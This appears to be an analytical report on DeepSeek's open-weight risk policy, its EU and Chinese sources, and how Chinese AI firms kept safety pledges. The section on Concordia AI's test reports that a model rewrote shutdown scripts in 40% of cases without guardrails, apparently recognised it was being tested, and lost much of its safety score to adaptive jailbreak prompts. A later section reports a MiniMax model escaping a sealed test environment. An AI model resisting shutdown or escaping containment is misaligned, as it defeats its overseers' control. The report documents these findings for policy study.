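| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

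For each harm, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release would add to the risk, by itself and cumulatively. 凤凰网科技 reported that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Companies promised in Seoul to stop developing a model in extreme cases, but none of these options requires DeepSeek to do so.

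### One model in three tiers

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to assess new models and has set no numerical limits.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
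| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

The new model averages 55, well below the closed models' 69, so an overall ranking would hide its high capability for manipulation. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek avoids this by classifying each area separately.

The company could approve the model for its website if the filters there catch most attempts at manipulation. But DeepSeek's experts judge that the remaining risk without the filters is too close to the red line, so they withhold the weights. They then retrain the model until its manipulation score falls to 60. That puts it in L2 for manipulation as well as cyberattacks, and the committee can approve the release of the weights if the model meets the L2 conditions.

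DeepSeek could also wait for a competitor to act. If a competitor releases an open-weight model that scores 75 for cyberattacks and 70 for manipulation, DeepSeek's original model drops to L1 in every area. The company could then publish the model's weights without a red-line analysis, even though the model would be as manipulative as before.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since a weaker model gives little to criminals who can already download a stronger one. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and the models could all become more dangerous together. The promise to record cumulative contributions to risk may be meant to address this, but L1 has no fixed upper limit. OpenAI, by contrast, defines its thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of what else is on the market.

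### Wording from Brussels

Much of the policy's vocabulary comes from European law. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that applies only to those developers. Independent experts led its drafting. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

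DeepSeek's use of the term "systemic risk" suggests EU influence. The company applies it to all four of its risks, as the EU does, while the Shanghai framework uses it for only one of four domains. DeepSeek also attributes those risks to "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (高影响力双重用途能力), IT之家 reported. "High-impact capabilities" is one of the EU AI Act's tests for systemic risk, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

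DeepSeek's four risk areas also match those in the Code. According to CSET, the Code requires developers always to assess cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear threats, as Concordia AI does on its monitoring platform, so DeepSeek may have taken the list from Concordia.

The definition of loss of control, however, almost certainly comes from the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code, reproduces the European definition. Both definitions begin with humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Then each gives a list:

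| DeepSeek's Chinese | Literal meaning | European wording |
|---|---|---|
| 自我推理 | self-reasoning | self-reasoning |
| 自我复制 | self-replication | self-replication |
| 自我改进 | self-improvement | self-improvement |
| 欺骗 | deception | deception |
| 抗拒修改既定目标 | resisting changes to set goals | resistance to goal modification |
| 寻求权力 | seeking power | power-seeking behaviour |
| 自主创建、改进人工智能模型或系统 | autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems | autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems |

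All seven items are in the same order, and few drafters would think of the phrase "self-reasoning". The only European item missing from DeepSeek's list, as 赵 gives it, is misalignment with human intent or values. The match is as close as the one between TC260's sentence on weapons and President Biden's executive order, and much closer than any in the December 2024 commitments. DeepSeek could have copied the list from the Code or from METR's template, which METR released into the public domain.

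Other parts of the policy point the same way, though less strongly. According to Liu, DeepSeek holds that risk depends on a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and where it runs. For example, a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to poses a different risk from one that does. METR likewise tells developers in its template to consider "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", where affordances include tools and the number of users. But the Shanghai framework also separates a model's capabilities from its tendencies and its environment, so DeepSeek could have taken the idea from a Chinese source.

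METR's template also includes a safety margin, which developers make larger or smaller depending on how uncertain they are. DeepSeek makes a safety margin a condition for releasing L3 weights. Engineers used safety margins for bridges and aircraft long before AI companies did, so the term alone would be weak evidence of where DeepSeek got the idea.

### Red lines from Shanghai and a committee from Beijing

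*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. 程 writes more generally that DeepSeek may base its red-line analysis on current frontier research. The two accounts are compatible, and DeepSeek had dealt with one of the framework's publishers weeks earlier. But the report about version 2.0 is secondhand and does not reproduce the categories, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek took beyond the names.

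DeepSeek also uses the red lines differently from the Shanghai framework, which applies them to every model that developers assess. DeepSeek first compares the model with its competitors and does a red-line analysis only if the model reaches L2. A model over a red line could therefore go without this analysis if it is weaker than the best open-weight model and that model is over the line too.

The ethics committee is the most clearly Chinese part of the policy. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review (科技伦理审查办法（试行）), in force since December 2023, require companies doing ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up a committee of at least seven people, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management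 Policy* (2026). Its name, 人工智能科技伦理委员会, adds "artificial intelligence" to the front of the official term for such a committee.

DeepSeek may not follow the measures in every respect. The measures call for committee members from outside the organisation, but DeepSeek draws its members from its management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases, but the committee that decides on the weights includes people from the teams that built the model and want to ship it.

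The committee also has a different job from the one the measures emphasise. The measures single out several kinds of AI project for a second review by outside experts, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. DeepSeek uses a Chinese kind of committee to review a largely European set of risks, deciding whether a model that might help with a cyberattack or resist being shut down is safe to release to the public.

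### What is new for open weights

The policy's rules on weights are its most original part. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* says people describe it as China's first frontier-risk policy designed for open-weight distribution.

DeepSeek's approach has precedents. Under the Code, as METR interprets it, developers do not need to protect a model strongly against theft if it is weaker than one the public can already download. L1 applies similar reasoning to deliberate release. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared them with both open and closed models, the same two reference groups DeepSeek uses. DeepSeek made such comparisons a standing rule, with a different procedure for each result.

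OpenAI's tests were also harsher in one respect. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, because an attacker with the weights could do the same. DeepSeek tested its model without filters but otherwise as released, so its results would not necessarily show what the model could do after someone had trained away its refusals.

DeepSeek argues that open weights help researchers, let outsiders inspect a model and allow defenders to run it on their own machines. It writes that it aims to manage the risks of releasing weights while keeping these benefits, not to treat openness as a risk in itself. This position is consistent with Xi's support for open-source AI. It also suits DeepSeek's business, because the company can withhold the weights of an L3 model it would otherwise have given away and still sell access through its API. A promise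 to stop development would hurt the business far more. If worries about growth kept red lines out of the December 2024 commitments, a red line that restricts only free downloads would be much easier to accept.

DeepSeek's policy also came after TC260 had published criteria for grading risks, which fits the suggestion that Chinese companies were waiting for official standards. But the policy's tiers do not resemble TC260's criteria.

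### Following European law because it is the law

A company may use foreign wording because a foreign regulator can fine it. It would have to comply even if it disliked the text and had nobody to impress, so this differs from both voluntary imitation and signalling. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AI Act controls access to a market.

The Act covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose model on the EU market, and suppliers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. If a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes that these requirements apply to open-source models too. Pinsent Masons explains that developers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once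 they reach the threshold, though they can argue that their model poses no systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* describes an internal document showing that the AI Office was monitoring DeepSeek closely, so the company had reason to expect attention.

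Whether the extra duties apply to a DeepSeek model depends on how much computation was used to train it. A common estimate is six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses to process each token, or piece of text) times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's later models could therefore be covered even if V3 was not, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

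The form of DeepSeek's document supports the legal explanation. METR's template follows the Code in having developers publish summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on each model. DeepSeek published a summary of an internal framework, and promises a model card with every release, describing the risks it tested, the results and why it went ahead. The cards will also list the architecture, number of parameters, distribution channels, licence and training data. The Act requires much of this information in a developer's technical documentation.

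The policy looks incomplete as a compliance document, though. METR's template defines tiers by what a model can do, while DeepSeek's tiers change with the competition. The policy describes how DeepSeek will follow news and research about its released models and take reports from the public, but not how it will report serious incidents to a regulator. No Chinese company was among the Code's first signatories in August 2025. DeepSeek's drafters most likely used the European texts partly because the company might have to answer to the AI Office, and then wrote their own rules for open weights, the question that mattered most to them.

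Legal compliance can't explain the December 2024 commitments. The Code was still a draft then, and the pledge has none of its distinctive wording.

### Concordia AI's test

Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that DeepSeek had previously assessed frontier risks without publishing the results. In 2026, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with results that outsiders could read. Concordia AI designed and ran the test and interpreted the results. The two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

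Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, two Chinese open-weight models (Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, in DeepSeek's four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** The model helped users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology and chemistry:** It beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. It knew a good deal of chemistry but was not the strongest model tested.
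- **Manipulation:** Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided harmful persuasion more often than before, but still less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control:** It had limited ability to copy or improve itself. Without guardrails, it rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails.

The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get past its defences. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

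Concordia found the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area. DeepSeek's later rules would rate it L1 in all of them, so the strictest parts of the policy would not have restricted the company's own flagship. Yet Concordia stresses that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy. The shutdown result shows why, because the 40% figure reflects how the model tends to behave, while the tiers depend on how capable it is. DeepSeek tests tendencies at every tier but has not published a pass mark for them.

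There is also reason for some caution about the 40% figure. Concordia often saw signs that the model knew it was being tested, particularly in tests of shutdown resistance, and a model may act differently outside a test. Concordia also had only API access, so it couldn't examine the model's internals.

The terms of the contract make the results more credible than those in an ordinary company report, though an evaluator that hopes for repeat business still has some reason to be lenient. Concordia also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek reportedly uses. In 2026 the EU's AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on who should count as a qualified, independent evaluator of models with systemic risk.

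### Other Chinese companies

MiniMax took a similar step with its M4 model but did not publish comparable tiers. In MiniMax's own evaluations, M4 had combined several software flaws to escape from a sealed test environment and gain greater access to an outside machine. Ma reported that MiniMax will offer the capabilities it left out of the public version to a small number of approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek's policy also allows for releasing a different version of a dangerous model, but MiniMax also restricts access based on who the user is.

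Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no thresholds or approval procedures for any of them. Ma does not name Zhipu, which signed the Seoul text, among these companies. The clearest red lines from any of the seventeen signatories therefore come from DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul text.

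## What the signatories did after signing

DeepSeek published its risk policy almost two years after it signed the December 2024 commitments. What the signatories did in the meantime helps distinguish between three explanations for the pledge. If the pledge only repeats a legal duty, companies should mostly keep it, because a regulator can punish violations. If they made it to impress foreigners, they can forget it once the publicity is over. If they adopted a Western practice, outsiders should be able to see evidence of it, such as safety test results published with a model.

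### The July 2025 disclosures

In spring 2025, CAICT asked the signatories to describe how they were carrying out the commitments. In July, about seven months after the first companies signed, 18 companies did so on a public website. By January 2026 the number of signatories had grown from 17 to 22, according to CAICT's blue book.

CAICT counts 43 practices in these disclosures, spread over the six original commitments. They include the structure of safety teams, plans for managing risk, safety risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. This works out to about 2.4 practices for each of the 18 companies, so on average a company covered at most 2.4 of the six commitments. However, CAICT calls the 43 practices "typical" (典型实践) and may have left others out.

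Elsewhere in the blue book, CAICT describes some of the signatories' work without connecting it to the pledge. iFlytek audits its code and runs penetration tests on its training platform and model interfaces. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that looks for flaws in AI infrastructure, and China Mobile wrote internal guidelines on AI risk. Alibaba has compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. iFlytek's tests are the most interesting example, because the companies had promised regular penetration tests and Chinese law did not generally require them. But CAICT gives no dates, so iFlytek may have been running them before it signed. None of the examples concerns weapons or loss of control.

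Outsiders can read the disclosures but have few ways to check them. A description of a red-teaming method shows how a company says it tests, but not what it found. CAICT suggests that the industry could in future use trial environments and work with third parties to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. Published scores would also be hard to compare because, according to CAICT, Chinese institutions have not agreed on test methods, datasets or measures.

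### Whether DeepSeek refused a second round

Observers have disagreed about whether DeepSeek, the signatory best known abroad, stayed out of the July 2025 commitments framework, a supposed second round of commitments.

DeepSeek very probably had nothing to sign in July 2025. In the blue book, CAICT reports how many companies had signed the December 2024 commitments, how many had disclosed their practices and even how many had signed in Seoul. For the July 2025 framework, it says only that it led the release and mentions no signatories. If companies had signed that framework, CAICT would very likely have reported the number. DeepSeek was also reportedly among the companies that disclosed their practices that month, which would be odd if it were backing away from the pledge.

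The 2025 framework added promises on misuse and international cooperation, but six months later no company was known to have signed them. The framework therefore provides limited evidence of whether companies keep such promises.

### How often Chinese developers publish test results

The largest count of published safety tests comes from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm. It looked at 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and searched for safety results that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings from a Reuters report:

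| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, published at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably came with some information about safety but no result for the model itself.

The low number of published results may understate how much testing companies do. Companies may test privately, as China Economic Review notes, and the figures also exclude the results they submit to regulators when they file a chatbot. DeepSeek is known to have assessed frontier risks without publishing its findings. Outsiders cannot distinguish unpublished testing from no testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for leaving it unclear whether it had tested its V3.2 model for safety, while judging that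 the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

The 3.6% figure is also a poor measure of what the companies did after signing, because the count starts almost four years before the pledge. If the nine developers had released models at a constant pace, about 600 of the 857 would have come out before December 2024 and about 260 afterwards. Even if all 31 results belonged to the later group, only 12% of its models would have one. The pace has probably risen since 2021, which would make the true share lower.

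Seven of the nine developers signed in December 2024, directly or through an affiliate: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. The other two, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the first seventeen signatories. SemiAnalysis did not cover the remaining ten signatories, which include Huawei, SenseTime and the two telecoms groups.

The companies promised to test models before release and to disclose their safety measures and their models' capabilities and limits, but they did not promise to publish test results. A company that red-teamed every model without publishing the results would still have kept its promise to test. The count is therefore weak evidence that any company broke the pledge, but much better evidence that Chinese developers had not adopted the practice, common among the leading American developers, of publishing safety results when they release a model.

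### The frameworks promised in Seoul

As Seoul signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had made a promise that is easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. AI Frontiers found no such framework from any of them in October 2025. None of the three appears to have published one by December 2026 either, although the evidence for the past year is thinner and foreign reviewers could have missed a document posted only in Chinese.

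Zhipu has the weakest excuse for missing the Paris summit deadline, since it had nine months to meet it. MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the summit and had only a weekend, but the deadline passed almost two years ago.

Ma reported restrictions on MiniMax's M4 model, which show that a company can act with some caution without a published framework. But users can't tell what would make MiniMax restrict its next model.

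More than a dozen of the seventeen other Seoul signatories published frameworks, so the Chinese companies did clearly worse on this promise. The signalling account explains this best, at least for the two companies that signed just before the summit, because they received whatever credit came with signing but didn't publish the frameworks that would have given outsiders some information.

### How American companies kept their promises

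Western companies also have a mixed record on other promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the American commitments of 2023, which the opening section of the Seoul commitments follows. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each practice shown in its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

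The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Like SemiAnalysis, Wang and colleagues could see only what companies chose to publish. A company may withhold details of how it guards its model weights to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so a low score on weight security may mean that the commitment didn't suit their work.

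The 53% and SemiAnalysis's 3.6% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that American companies are fifteen times as good. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for each practice it documented, even if one document covered them all. SemiAnalysis looked for a separate result for each of 857 releases. A developer that published one thorough safety report and then released 20 more models without one could score well by the first method and very badly by the second.

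The White House also did less than CAICT to follow up. Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a way to monitor the American commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises. The Chinese signatories did something close to this after seven months, because CAICT could ask its alliance's members for the information. The tradition of self-discipline pacts explains this reporting better than the Seoul commitments do. Wang and colleagues' other main demand, that outsiders be able to verify the disclosures, remains unmet in China.

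More recent reviews also find weaknesses on both sides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. That December, Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the institute's next index judged Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta "far short of emerging global standards". DeepSeek ranked seventh of eight companies in the same index. According to NBC News' *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, it lost marks for having no published safety framework, unlike all the leading American companies, and no disclosed whistleblowing policy.

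The institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and chooses reviewers who share that concern, so its grades are probably strict, but it is strict with every company. Academic researchers found a similar gap for AI agents. Of 30 leading agents, most of them American or Chinese, only four had developers who had published a safety document specific to the agent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July 2026 some Western companies were also dropping their promises.

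Poor compliance with voluntary promises is therefore not unique to Chinese companies, and by itself it can't show that the Chinese pledge was insincere. The difference is that the leading American developers publish frameworks and test results, which critics can then find inadequate. Until DeepSeek released its policy, critics of Chinese developers usually had much less to examine.

### What kind of safety work continued

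Chinese companies most regularly do the safety work that regulators require. After the 2026 World AI Conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority of their own. Regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and content, and less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Several people at the conference blamed American limits on computing power, which they said left developers with less of it for testing. That may be partly true, but it doesn't explain why companies don't share the results of the tests they do run.

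New official tests follow the same priorities. In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark because it found existing frameworks inadequate (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's filing standard, so the centre is very likely using that standard's list, which is mostly about content.

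CAICT's own benchmark has progressed further. CAICT runs the tests with more than 30 organisations through the AIIA, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* mentions an earlier comparison of three Chinese safety evaluations in which CAICT's stood out for its regular updates. In 2025 CAICT added a category for frontier risks. It has also published some results, but not in a form that holds any company to account. For example, the blue book reports that more than 10% of language models' outputs and more than 30% of multimodal models' outputs contained made-up information, but it doesn't name the models.

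All this fits the content-security account best. The companies had legal reasons to test for forbidden content before they signed, and they continued testing afterward. Where the pledge went beyond the law, as with red-teaming and penetration tests, there are descriptions of methods and a few examples but almost no published results. If the companies had fully adopted the Western practice by signing, there would probably be more evidence of it. Still, the pledge seems to have been somewhat more than a pure publicity exercise, because 18 companies answered a Chinese think tank's questions long after foreign interest in the launch had passed.

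The evidence for adaptation is stronger over a longer period, and it is easy to see among researchers. Concordia AI's database shows Chinese safety papers rising from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. At one event in China, researchers presented work that credited METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as inspiration. One large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report on them. But the growth in papers began before the companies pledged to do safety research, so the pledge can't have started it.
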